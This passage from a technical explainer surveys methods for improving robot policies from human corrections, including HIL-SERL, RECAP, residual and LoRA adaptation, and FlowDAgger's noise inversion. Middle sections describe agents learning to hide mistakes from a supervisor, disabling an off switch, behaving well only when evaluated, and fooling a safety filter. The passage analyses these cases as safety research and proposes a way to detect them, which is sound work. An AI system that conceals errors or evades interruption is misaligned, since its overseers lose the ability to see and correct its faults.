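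### HIL-SERL: a reward for success

A year later, some of the same researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the robot a reward for completing the task and stopped penalising takeovers. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) named their system HIL-SERL (Human-in-the-Loop Sample-Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning) in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*.

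The reward comes from a classifier, a small network that detects from camera images whether the task is complete. To train it, an operator typically records about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the robot starts to practise. When it gets stuck or seems about to fail, the operator takes over with a SpaceMouse.

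HIL-SERL stores the data in two collections. The first holds demonstrations and corrections, and the second holds everything that happens during practice, again including the corrections. Each training batch takes half of its samples from each collection, so corrections appear more often than their share of the recordings. Two networks then train together. The first estimates $Q$ by minimising

$$\left(Q(s,a) - \left[r + \gamma\, \bar{Q}(s',a')\right]\right)^2, \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

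where $s'$ is the next situation, $\bar{Q}$ is a slowly updated copy of the same network, and $a'$ is an action drawn from the current policy $\pi$. If there is no reward yet, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the estimate for the next situation is 0.8, the target is about 0.79. An estimate of 0.5 for the current action then rises towards 0.79. Repeating this over many samples carries information about success backwards from the end of the task. The second network is the policy, which learns to choose actions with a high estimated $Q$, with a small bonus for variety.

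The policy therefore learns from a correction what happens after an action, but it does not have to copy the correction. If the operator takes a detour, the robot can later find a shorter route.

The comparison with HG-DAgger used the same number of practice episodes and roughly the same number of takeovers:

| Task | Practice | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL |
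|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 and 4.8 |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 and 6.7 |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel, two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 and 8.8 |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 and 13.6 |
| Mounting a timing belt, two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 and 7.2 |

Each figure comes from 100 trials, so a perfect score is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Across all tasks, the imitation policies averaged a 49.7% success rate and took 9.6 seconds, compared with 100% and 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL. In two fast tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, it was impractical for a person to take over, so the imitation policies learned from demonstrations alone.

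Another experiment tested whether the corrections were necessary. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for the pan. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot failed at all three. A policy rewarded only at the end of a task has nothing to learn from until it succeeds at least once, and on the dashboard it evidently needed a person's corrections to reach that first success.

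Luo and colleagues also advise operators against repeated long takeovers that lead straight to success, especially early in training, because these inflate the $Q$ estimates and make training unstable. The policy improved faster when operators made short, specific corrections.

HIL-SERL (2024) trains a small network from scratch for each task. *EXPO-FT* (2026) pointed out that it does not fine-tune a pretrained VLA, and so makes no use of the VLA's earlier training. Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, published a method for training an entire VLA in November 2025.

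### RECAP: practice for a whole VLA

$\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called RECAP, short for RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies. RECAP trains a model, also called $\pi^*_{0.6}$, that has a vision-language part with about 4 billion weights and an action expert with 860 million.

Many reinforcement learning algorithms directly raise the probability of good actions. This is difficult with flow matching, which produces an action chunk without readily giving its probability. RECAP instead trains the model to reproduce both good and bad actions, each labeled as good or bad. During operation, the label is always set to "Advantage: positive" to prompt the model for good actions.

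Each round starts with the robot attempting the task, sometimes alone and sometimes with an operator who can take over. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every step until the end, then 0 for success or a large negative number for failure. A separate value network trains on all the data for the task so far and learns to predict the return, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of remaining steps. The advantage of an action then follows from what happened over the next $N$ steps:

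$$A_t = \sum_{i=t}^{t+N-1} r_i + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observed at step $t$. For example, suppose the network expects 40 more steps, so $V(o_t)$ is −40. Ten steps later it expects 25 more. The advantage is −10 − 25 + 40 = +5, because the robot is five steps ahead of expectations. If the network still expected 35 steps, the advantage would be −5.

The label $I_t$ is positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, and it is always positive for a correction. The VLA then minimises

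$$-\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell) - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I_t, o_t, \ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction and $\alpha$ sets the balance between training without the label and training with it. In practice, the training program drops the label at random, and the usual flow-matching error stands in for the probability of the continuous actions.

To see why the label helps, suppose a robot picks up a shirt by the hem in 80% of its attempts and by the collar in 20%. Hem attempts get a positive label 25% of the time, and collar attempts 75%. Positive hem attempts then make up 20% of all attempts, and positive collar attempts 15%. A model asked for positive actions therefore chooses the collar 43% of the time (15 out of 35), up from 20%. Another round of practice can raise this share further.

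The tasks were much longer than those for HIL-SERL. Two arms folded T-shirts and shorts as well as a wide variety of other laundry, made a double espresso with a commercial machine, and built, labelled and stacked cardboard boxes from a factory. On the varied laundry and the espresso, the final models had more than twice as many successes per hour as versions that had learned from demonstrations but had not practised, and about half the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry, which Amin and colleagues tested on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. They also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight.

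They reported the amount of practice in attempts, not hours. With T-shirts and shorts, each of two rounds used 300 attempts across four robots, all without corrections, and successes per hour rose by 50% over the two rounds. With boxes, each of two rounds used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with an operator ready to take over. Successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. If every attempt had used the full time allowed in testing, a round would have taken about 17 robot-hours for T-shirts and shorts and 160 for boxes.

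On the T-shirt task, RECAP also did better than two other ways of using the same data. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which copies high-advantage actions more strongly than others, produced a much slower policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps towards better actions, was stable only with very small steps and gained little.

None of these comparisons shows how much the corrections contributed. The T-shirt robot improved without corrections, as did a robot that had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, which reached 97% after two rounds of 600 attempts. The box task used corrections, but the main experiments did not include a version without them. Amin and colleagues describe corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone. They note that a takeover disrupts the task, that even experts correct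 inconsistently, and that corrections do little for speed.

RECAP does not settle the problem of forgetting either. Each tested model specialized in one task, and every round restarted from the pretrained checkpoint to keep the model from drifting over several updates. Like Sirius, RECAP learns in batches rather than after every correction.

### Where this work stood in late 2026

RECAP quickly became a standard for comparison. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapted it to Nvidia's GR00T model for humanoid robots in shops, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used it as a baseline for learning from 96 robots. Both kept the rule that corrections always count as positive. The official code and checkpoints were unavailable when *RePO-VLA* (2026) was submitted, so independent researchers had to rebuild the method before using it.

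Results from these reconstructions vary. In *Mulligan* (2026), RECAP scored below another reinforcement learning method on identical simulated data in every group of tests. *SimPT* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) improved RECAP by smoothing the value network's predictions over time and by predicting the value of each attempt with networks that had not trained on it. With these changes, a real robot plugged in an Ethernet cable from 24 of 25 starting situations (96%), up from 18 (72%), though the size of the gain is uncertain with so few trials.

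Other teams questioned the quality of the corrections. Amin and colleagues had acknowledged that labeling every correction as positive makes sense only if experts always correct well. *GAINS* (2026) starts from the observation that real takeovers are often late, inconsistent or noisy. *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers as data of mixed quality. A person who takes control of a humanoid with multi-fingered hands first has to match its pose, and the recording includes these awkward first movements. A value network can in principle separate these movements from the useful part of the correction.

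Many of these systems still learn mostly from demonstrations. *BEE* (2026) adds reinforcement learning to a frozen VLA. Its robots began with 200 to 900 demonstrations per task, far more data than they gathered while practicing. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), fine-tuning on demonstrations from the target robot remains the default, while reinforcement learning from deployment has recently become practical at scale.

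### How a policy could learn to hide its mistakes

The objection to this kind of learning is that a robot can improve its return by making its mistakes harder to see. In RLIF, the highest possible return is zero, and any policy that nobody interrupts achieves it. Suppose one policy scratches the socket in 20% of its insertions and the supervisor notices half of the scratches, so the expected penalty is 0.1 per insertion. Another policy scratches it in 30% of insertions, but its gripper blocks the view, so the supervisor notices only one scratch in six and the expected penalty is 0.05. Training on takeovers alone favours the second policy, even though it does more damage. The robot can learn this without any concept of a supervisor, by trying both ways of holding the plug and keeping the one with fewer penalties.

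The guarantee for RLIF rules this out by assuming that the chance of a takeover depends on how bad the action is, not on how visible it is. In an experiment with the simulated walker, RLIF scored 103 with a supervisor that walked badly itself but judged well. The score fell to 67 when the supervisor's judgement was poorer and to 34 when it was poorest. These results show that a policy can end up much worse when the supervisor intervenes at the wrong moments. They do not show that the policies had learned to exploit gaps in the supervisor's judgement, since misleading penalties could have lowered the scores without any such gap.

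### Safe interruptibility

The worry predates these robots, and the problem can arise even without an explicit penalty. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong described a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or carry in more important boxes from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in, so it gets no reward for the boxes it was going to carry. It may therefore learn to stay inside, although the person only wanted to keep it dry.

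Their proof includes a numerical example. Rewards count half as much with each step into the future, so $\gamma$ is 0.5. One option gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, worth 1.8 in total. Another gives 1 at every step, worth 2, but passes through a state where a supervisor can interrupt, and an interrupted step gives no reward. If the supervisor interrupts at least half the time, the second option is worth no more than 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account chooses the first.

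Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Such an agent has no reason to prevent interruptions or to seek them. Whether an algorithm has this property can depend on a small detail of its update. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, move their estimates towards these targets:

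$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{t+1})$$

Here $a_{t+1}$ is the action the robot carried out next. If a supervisor forces the robot to stop, Sarsa includes the stop in its estimate and learns to avoid $s'$. Q-learning uses the best action available in $s'$, whether or not the supervisor allowed it, so the interruption does not lower the estimate. Sarsa becomes safe if it uses an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

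The proofs for these algorithms assume a finite set of situations, each of which the agent keeps visiting, and a correct reward that does not depend on interruptions. RLIF violates the last condition by design because it derives its reward from interventions. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy search, which adjusts a policy directly according to its total reward, can easily be made safe.

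*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this analysis and tested it in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent had to reach a goal but could first disable the switch that let a supervisor stop it. Ordinary Sarsa and evolution strategies, a form of policy search, disabled the switch, while Q-learning and the modified Sarsa did not.

Another of their experiments deals more directly with hidden mistakes. A supervisor ran each policy in a simulation and stopped it in the real task if it had exploited a flaw in the reward there. In all 100 training runs, evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning's policies exploited the flaw in both, so the supervisor caught them every time, and they earned less reward.

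### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) frames the problem in terms of what the robot knows about a person's wishes. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide. It does not know the action's value to the person, $U$. Switching off has a value of zero. If the person always permits good actions and stops bad ones, letting them decide has an expected value of $E[\max(U,0)]$, which is at least as high as that of either other option.

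Suppose the robot gives a 60% chance to $U = 1$ and a 40% chance to $U = -1$. Acting at once is worth 0.2 on average, and letting a perfect judge decide is worth 0.6. If the person makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, asking is worth 0.3. At an error rate of 45%, asking is worth 0.15, so the robot does better by acting without asking. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by asking even a perfect judge. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proved a weaker result for people who make mistakes: the robot will leave the off switch enabled only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty may not be enough.

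In this game, a takeover is useful because it gives the robot information about what the person wants. RLIF treats a takeover only as a penalty, and the robot has no uncertainty about whether minimising that penalty is the right objective, so the game's protection does not apply to RLIF.

### What a task reward changes

HIL-SERL and RECAP answer much of the objection by rewarding success separately. Their rewards contain no penalty for a takeover, so a hidden mistake that spoils the task brings no gain. A designer could also combine the two signals and train a policy to maximise

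$$P(\text{success}) - \lambda\, E[\text{number of takeovers}]$$

where $\lambda$ is the cost of one takeover. A change that hides mistakes pays off only if $\lambda$ times the number of takeovers it avoids exceeds the loss in success. With $\lambda = 0.1$, avoiding one takeover in every two attempts would justify a loss of up to five percentage points. With no reward for success, as in RLIF, it would justify any loss at all.

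However, the task reward misses faults it does not measure. A classifier that checks whether a memory card is in its slot may give the full reward to a robot that has bent a hidden pin. Luo and colleagues sometimes had to collect extra examples because the HIL-SERL classifier had mistaken failures for successes. In RECAP, a person judges the outcome and can consider more aspects of quality, but the judgment still depends on what that person sees.

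The update rule also affects whether a robot learns to seek or avoid interruptions. The target in HIL-SERL uses an action from the robot's own policy, like the safe version of Sarsa, which should leave the robot with little tendency to do either. But the theorem does not extend to neural networks with limited data, and the inflated estimates after long takeovers suggest that the person's successes can raise the robot's estimates of its own performance. The value network in RECAP learns from everything in the recordings, including rescues. If an operator regularly saves a badly gripped box, the network may rate the bad grip higher than it would without the operator. The robot could then come to rely on takeovers, which safe interruptibility rules out just as much as avoiding them.

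Pure imitation largely avoids both incentives because training compares each action with a recorded one and ignores the action's results. A weaker version of the problem remains when developers add the robot's own unaided successes to the training data, as with FlowDAgger. If the supervisor misses a fault in one of those runs, the policy learns to repeat it.

### Whether robots have done this

None of the robot experiments with RLIF, HIL-SERL or RECAP showed a robot learning to evade its supervisor or conceal mistakes. The clearest demonstrations of such behaviour come from small simulated worlds. Langlois and Everitt also mention a 2018 case in which a software agent learned to fool a trained filter meant to block its dangerous actions. These agents could try an action millions of times, while the RLIF arm practised for 20 minutes with an operator watching, on tasks where failure was easy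 to see.

The robot experiments were not designed to detect such behaviour either. Several of the papers report a falling number of takeovers as a sign of progress, but the number would also fall if the supervisor were missing more mistakes. HIL-SERL's 100 unaided trials per task are better evidence because they measure success separately from takeovers, but they would not reveal damage that the success check doesn't detect. A direct test would train one policy with a penalty for takeovers and another without it, both under a supervisor who sees only some of the camera feeds. Other people would then count each policy's mistakes using all the feeds. If a larger share of the penalised policy's mistakes happened out of the supervisor's view, the penalty would be the likely cause.

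## Correcting a robot without retraining its main model, 2024 to 2026

RECAP updates the weights of an entire VLA in every round of practice. That suits a developer who collects hundreds of attempts per round, but not a factory where an operator has just corrected a robot ten times on the same plug. Starting in 2024, several groups looked for ways to learn from a few corrections while keeping the main model frozen.

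Limited memory and time make it hard to update the whole model. During fine-tuning, a computer has to store extra numbers for every weight it changes. Physical Intelligence reports that full fine-tuning of π0, its VLA with 3.3 billion weights, takes 70 GB of graphics memory (cited in Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025, *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*). Consumer graphics cards have much less. In *FlowCorrect*, Welte, Shi and colleagues (2026) needed 53 minutes on average to retrain even a small single-task policy on new corrections.

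Updating can also make the robot worse at the task it is supposed to learn. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned policies for two tasks, using 50 episodes of corrections for each task. Success rates fell by 30 percentage points on one task and 15 on the other, averaged over three ways of collecting the corrections. Retraining from scratch on both the original training data, which this method requires, and the corrections kept the movements stable. But success rates hardly changed, because the corrections were a small share of the data.

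A flow-matching policy computes its action as

$$a = G_\theta(s, w)$$

where $G$ stands for the whole sequence of flow steps, $\theta$ for the weights, $s$ for what the robot senses and $w$ for the noise input. A small trainable part can act on the finished action, on the weights, on the individual flow steps or on the noise input.

### Adding a correction to the action

A residual policy is a small network whose output is added to the action of a frozen policy. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *TRANSIC*, combined one with a gate that switches it on and off:

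$$a = a_{\text{base}} + g(s, a_{\text{base}})\,\Delta(s, a_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\Delta$ is the residual policy and $g$ is the gate, which is 0 or 1. Both learn from interventions in which a person takes over the robot with a SpaceMouse. The residual policy trains on the difference between the robot's joint positions before and after the intervention, and the gate learns to predict whether a person would have intervened.

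The base policies were trained in a simulator and tested on four steps of a furniture assembly with a real arm. With 17 to 100 corrected attempts per step, average success rose from 34% to 81%. HG-DAgger and IWR, which update the policy itself, reached 43% and 46%. On the grasping step, IWR's success rate fell from 65% to 40% when the researchers doubled the number of corrections, a drop they attributed to forgetting. Without the gate, success at screwing in a table leg fell from 85% to 55%, probably because people intervened only about 20% of the time and a network trained on all the data learns mostly to output zero.

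These were small policies for single tasks, and their success rates are out of date, but the design has lasted. *Compliant Residual DAgger* changed the correction from taking over the robot to pushing a handle on the end of its arm while the policy keeps running. The person can feel what the policy is doing and correct it only as much as necessary. The residual policy also receives force readings, which the base policy never had, and outputs a target force as well as a change of position. It computes new actions 50 times per second, while the base policy computes a chunk of actions once per second. This is close to the fast reaction to touch that was still a long-term goal for Rho-alpha in January 2026.

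With 50 episodes of corrections per task, the robot's success rate rose from 40% to 100% at standing up books on a shelf and from 20% to 70% at fitting a belt onto two pulleys, in 20 trials each. When the corrections came from ordinary takeovers instead, the success rates were 45 and 30 percentage points lower, respectively. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the abrupt change of control, which adds movements to the recording that the person did not intend.

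They also tried updating the residual policy more often, after the first 20 episodes and then after every ten. Training became unstable, and the final policy failed every time on the book task, whereas a single update on all 50 episodes gave a 100% success rate. The result comes from only one task, but it is a reason for caution about robots that learn after every few corrections.

The main weakness of residual policies is that adding a correction to the base policy's action can produce a movement the base policy would not make. Suppose a gripper passes a cable 3 cm to the left or 3 cm to the right, depending on the noise input. An operator has corrected several left-hand passes by moving the gripper 2 cm further left. If the residual policy repeats this shift on a right-hand pass, the gripper ends up 1 cm from the cable. A residual policy that receives the base action as an input can distinguish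 the two cases, but Xu and colleagues had mixed results with this input and used it only for the books. They also recommend starting with a base policy that succeeds in at least 10% to 20% of attempts.

One way to restrain such edits is to compare each action with those of an expert. In *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a small separate flow on expert demonstrations and use it to check every action chunk a frozen model proposes. One backward step of this flow gives an estimate of the noise behind the chunk:

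$$\hat z = a - v(a, 1, s)$$

If $\hat z$ is unusually large compared with its values for expert actions, the same flow revises the chunk while keeping it close to the original proposal. Otherwise the robot executes the chunk unchanged. On a real arm, this raised successful charger insertions from 18 out of 40 to 40 out of 40. The method needs demonstrations rather than corrections, so it does not directly use an operator's takeover. Reinforcement learning can also train a residual policy. *Residual Compliant Policy* (2026) adds one trained this way to a flow-matching policy.

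### Changing the weights a little

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) comes from work on language models. It leaves each large weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two narrow ones:

$$W' = W + BA, \qquad a = G_{\theta + \Delta\theta}(s, w)$$

$\Delta\theta$ stands for all these additions together. If $W$ has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million weights. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 2,000 rows and 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows and 2,000 columns, so training changes only 32,000 numbers. Like ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA can use demonstrations or corrections as its training signal. For π0, it reduces the memory requirement from 70 GB to 22.5 GB. Engineers can restore the original model exactly by removing the additions.

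Training only a few weights can still change a robot's behaviour substantially, because every task uses the altered matrices. Murray and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for π0.5 on corrections in simulation, and average success over twelve tasks rose from 53% to 68%. But when they adapted the model to a hammering task alone, its success on five other tasks fell from 96% to 30%.

### Bending the flow near a mistake

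FlowCorrect, which Welte and colleagues published in February 2026, is designed to keep a LoRA change local. It is meant for near misses, such as a gripper that closes a centimetre beside a cup. The operator holds down a button on a virtual-reality controller and moves the controller slightly. Software adds this movement to the policy's action, then gradually reduces it after the operator releases the button.

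The method changes the velocity at each step of the flow:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{1}{K}\left[v(x_k, t_k, s) + g(s)\,\Delta v(x_k, t_k, s)\right]$$

LoRA additions with about 10,000 weights in the last part of the network produce $\Delta v$, and a small gate $g$ decides whether to apply it. To train the additions, a computer starts from the noise input that led to the mistake and runs the flow forward. At each step, the total velocity should approach

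$$v^*_k = \frac{a^* - x_k}{1 - t_k}$$

where $a^*$ is the corrected action. This is the constant velocity that would arrive at $a^*$ exactly at the end. Halfway through the flow, for example, if the vector has reached 1.0 and the corrected value is 1.6, the target velocity is 0.6 divided by 0.5, or 1.2. The gate trains afterwards, on whether the person made a correction in the period the chunk covers.

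Welte and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm with four tasks, including inserting a part into an angle grinder and pouring. Each base policy had learned from only eight demonstrations. For each task, they chose four situations in which the policy did badly and recorded ten corrected attempts in each, plus a few successful attempts without corrections.

| | Base policy | FlowCorrect | Retraining the whole policy |
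|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in the corrected situations | 4 of 160 | 134 of 160 | 147 of 160 |
| Average success over 30 starting positions per task | 50% | 65% | 57.5% |
| Graphics memory for the update | – | 4.4 GB | 19.2 GB |
| Time for the update | – | 30 min | 53 min |

Retraining fixed more of the situations that people had corrected, but FlowCorrect did better across the workspace. Without its gate, FlowCorrect's average over the 30 positions fell to 54%, so most of its gain there came from the gate.

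FlowCorrect struggled when two corrections conflicted. In the pick-and-place task, two of the difficult positions were close together but needed corrections in different directions. The method learned one perfectly but succeeded in only three of ten attempts at the other. It also succeeded in only two of ten attempts at pouring from a smaller cup, while retraining succeeded every time. A nudge shows where the gripper should go in one scene, and the small additions apparently did not learn how that position depends on the height of the cup.

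These policies were far smaller than a VLA. *FAVR* (November 2026) trains a residual inside the flow of a frozen VLA, but it uses demonstrations rather than corrections.

### Choosing the noise input

Diffusion steering via reinforcement learning (DSRL), the method of Wagenmaker and colleagues, leaves both the weights and the flow as they are. Instead of drawing the noise input at random, DSRL trains a small network $\pi_\phi$ to choose it:

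$$a = G_\theta(s, \pi_\phi(s))$$

The learning algorithm treats the frozen model as part of the robot. It sets the model's noise input, the arm moves, and the algorithm receives a reward if the task succeeds. Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can therefore do the training. The algorithm doesn't need access to the model's weights, so in principle a customer could steer a model that runs on its developer's servers, if the developer lets customers set the noise input.

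The frozen model also makes it possible to learn about noise inputs without moving the robot. A computer can take a stored observation, try many noise inputs and see which action each of them produces. One version of DSRL uses this to train two value networks. The first learns the value of actions from recorded attempts, and the second learns to match it:

$$Q_{\text{noise}}(s, w) \approx Q_{\text{action}}(s, G_\theta(s, w))$$

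On a simulated assembly task, this version needed about half as much practice as the simpler one, which learns only from the noise inputs the robot has used.

The researchers used the simpler version for π0. In simulation, its chunks contained 50 steps of 32 numbers each, so a full noise input had 1,600 numbers, too many for efficient trial and error. DSRL set only 32 numbers and repeated them at every step. A version of π0 with shorter chunks controlled a real arm. After 80 practice attempts, it switched on a toaster in 18 of 20 trials, up from 5. After 65 practice attempts at putting a spoon on a plate, it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, up from 15. The steering network trained on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory, although π0 ran on a separate server.

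In another experiment, the base policy, trained on ten demonstrations, put a cube in a bowl in two of ten attempts. About 40 practice attempts with DSRL raised this to nine of ten. RLPD, the algorithm behind RLIF, started from the same demonstrations but without a trained policy, and it never succeeded in testing, even when a person corrected it during practice.

DSRL needs a reward, and someone or something has to reset the scene after each attempt. It also has little to learn from if the base policy almost never succeeds. In *UniSteer*, Lu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested DSRL with π0 on four real tasks, including stacking blocks and folding a towel. Average success rose from 20% to 55%. From starting positions that the demonstrations had not covered, the steered policy succeeded in only one of twelve attempts.

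UniSteer, which came partly from Microsoft Research, adds human corrections to this process. Like FlowDAgger, it converts each corrective action into a noise input that would have produced it. The steering network first learns to imitate these noise inputs and then improves through reinforcement learning. After an average of 66 minutes of training per task, the success rate reached 90%, and the policy succeeded in all twelve attempts from the unfamiliar positions. The usual method of imitating corrections, which updates the policy's actions, reached 60%.

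### A safeguard and a ceiling

A steering network only selects among the actions that the frozen model has learned to make from ordinary random noise. To see what this means, suppose that in some situation the demonstrated movements are normally distributed, with an average of 1.5 mm and a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. A perfectly trained flow then turns a noise input $w$ into

$$a = 1.5 + 0.2\,w$$

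About 99% of random draws lie between −2.5 and 2.5, which gives movements between 1.0 and 2.0 mm. A steering network restricted to this range can choose any of these movements but no others, so even bad training cannot make it send the arm 50 mm sideways. A residual policy can make a movement that large unless a separate limit prevents it.

The same restriction becomes a problem if someone moves the socket and the right movement is now 5 mm, because no permitted noise input produces that movement, however many corrections the operator gives. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this limit for FlowDAgger and suggest more data or changes to the weights in such cases. Methods for changing the weights are still improving. *OGPO* (2026), for example, is meant to fine-tune entire flow and diffusion policies with less practice. Residual policies don't have this particular limit, so the one in *Compliant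 Residual DAgger* could add force control to a policy that had none.

The restriction comes from the range of the noise, not from the flow. In the example, a noise input of 17.5 would give exactly 5 mm. Lu and colleagues proved more generally that if the velocity changes at a limited rate as the vector changes, exactly one noise input produces each possible action. But the network almost never trains on noise as extreme as 17.5, so its real output there may be nothing like the formula's result. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore limit the size of every number in the noise input, usually to a maximum between 1 and 3 when the robot learns by practising.

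These limits do not guarantee familiar behaviour in a large model, because a noise input of many numbers can be unusual as a whole even if each number is ordinary. With π0, DSRL repeats the same 32 numbers throughout a chunk, a pattern that random sampling would practically never produce. π0 still made useful movements from it, so the range of workable noise inputs is wider than the argument assumes, and where it ends is harder to determine.

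The safeguard also gives little assurance that movements are harmless. The movements a model has learned include its mistakes, and a steering network with a faulty reward could make the robot jam the plug every time. Even if each chunk is familiar, the sequence may lead to situations absent from the training data. Noise steering mainly prevents the kind of erratic movement that Xu and colleagues saw after fine-tuning.

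How much steering can improve a policy depends more on the variety of its movements than on its average success. In a simulated task, Wagenmaker and colleagues steered policies that had each learned from experienced, adequate or inexperienced operators. The policy that learned from inexperienced operators started lower but soon caught up. A policy trained on very uniform data may offer too few alternative movements to choose from. The researchers have no way to measure in advance how far a given policy can improve.

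### Is noise a good way to control a robot?

Nobody designed the noise input as a way to control the robot, and training does not require similar noise inputs to produce similar actions or useful actions to be easy to find.

*You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) reports that using the same noise input in every situation can improve a policy. In tests on physical robots, inputs found by search beat random sampling far more often than chance would explain. For π0, trying random inputs with all 1,600 numbers worked about as well as reinforcement learning on the reduced set. Good noise inputs are therefore fairly common, at least for the tasks in that study. However, searching for one good input is easier than learning to choose the right input at each moment.

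*From Noise to Control* (2026) argues that optimising the noise directly is often ill-conditioned: a small change in the noise can correspond to a very large change in the robot's action, or the reverse. It proposes training policies with a purpose-built set of controls instead. In the formula above, if the demonstrations are so uniform that the standard deviation is 0.01 mm, two corrections that differ by only 0.02 mm correspond to noise inputs that differ by 2, nearly the distance from an average draw to a rare one. Demonstrations of precise tasks such as plug insertion are likely to be this uniform.

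*Not All Policies Are Equal* (2026), a master's thesis from the University of Washington, found this pattern in trained policies. Some policies reproduced actions well, but small differences between actions led to large differences in the recovered noise, and many noise inputs produced nearly the same movement. Extra training penalties made the noise easier to control in small policies and allowed successful steering on real robots. In larger policies like π0, the penalties often made the recovered noise more stable but could make the policy itself less successful, for instance by disturbing the timing of its grasps.

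UniSteer's results show that the approach can work in practice despite this problem. In a small test with two tasks, Lu and colleagues converted corrections into noise inputs and trained the steering network on them, and the robot succeeded in all 16 attempts. When they used a less accurate method to find the noise inputs, it succeeded in only seven.

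## FlowDAgger, Microsoft's correction method of July 2026

FlowDAgger adapts a robot model without changing its weights. It uses a person's corrections to learn which noise input the model should start from. Murray and colleagues tested it mainly on π0.5 and reported no results for Rho-alpha.

An operator corrects the robot with movements, but the steering network has to output noise inputs, so FlowDAgger converts the movements into noise. UniSteer did this in May 2026 with almost the same calculation, although the FlowDAgger paper does not cite it. Unlike UniSteer, FlowDAgger relies on imitation alone, so nobody has to define a reward. It also trains on the robot's successful runs, which keeps the network from overreacting to a few corrections.

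### The correction loop

With the plug and the surge protector, one round works as follows:

1. The robot works under the frozen model while an operator watches. At first the noise input is random, as usual.
2. The plug sticks on the rim of the socket. The operator takes over and frees it, and a computer records what the robot sensed, $s$, and the action chunk the operator carried out, $a^*$.
3. The computer runs the frozen model backwards to find $w^*$, the noise input from which the model would have produced $a^*$ itself. Murray and colleagues call this action inversion.
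4. A small steering network trains to output $w^*$ when the robot senses $s$.
5. The robot goes back to work with the network choosing the noise input, and the operator corrects whatever mistakes remain.

The last step makes this a form of DAgger, because later corrections come from situations that the adapted policy reaches. As in DSRL, training updates only the steering network $\pi_\phi$. This network always gives the same output for the same observation, so the adapted policy is no longer random.

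### Running the model backwards

The model builds a chunk in $K$ steps of length $\Delta t = 1/K$:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \Delta t\, v(x_k, t_k, s)$$

Inversion starts from the finished chunk, $x_K = a^*$, and has to recover each earlier vector in turn. Rearranging the step gives

$$x_k = x_{k+1} - \Delta t\, v(x_k, t_k, s)$$

but the unknown $x_k$ appears on both sides, because the model computed the velocity at the start of the step. FlowDAgger solves the equation by repeated substitution, known as fixed-point iteration. It guesses that $x_k$ equals $x_{k+1}$, puts the guess into the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess:

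$$x_k^{(m+1)} = x_{k+1} - \Delta t\, v\big(x_k^{(m)}, t_k, s\big), \qquad x_k^{(0)} = x_{k+1}$$

For example, suppose the vector is a single number, the velocity is $v = 1 - x$, there are two steps of 0.5, and the operator's action was 0.8. Each forward step moves the number halfway to 1, so a noise input of 0.2 becomes 0.6 and then 0.8. The exact answer is therefore 0.2.

A quicker method is to go backwards once, using the velocity at the end of each step. At 0.8 the velocity is 0.2, and subtracting half of that gives 0.7. At 0.7 the velocity is 0.3, and subtracting half of that gives 0.55. But a noise input of 0.55 generates 0.8875, well above the operator's 0.8.

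Fixed-point iteration gets much closer. To undo the last step, five iterations move the guess from 0.8 to 0.7, 0.65, 0.625, 0.6125 and then 0.60625, near the true value of 0.6. Five more iterations undo the first step.

| Method | After undoing the last step | Noise input | Action it regenerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| One explicit reverse pass | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.8875 |
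| Five iterations per step | 0.606 | 0.225 | 0.806 |

The guesses converge if

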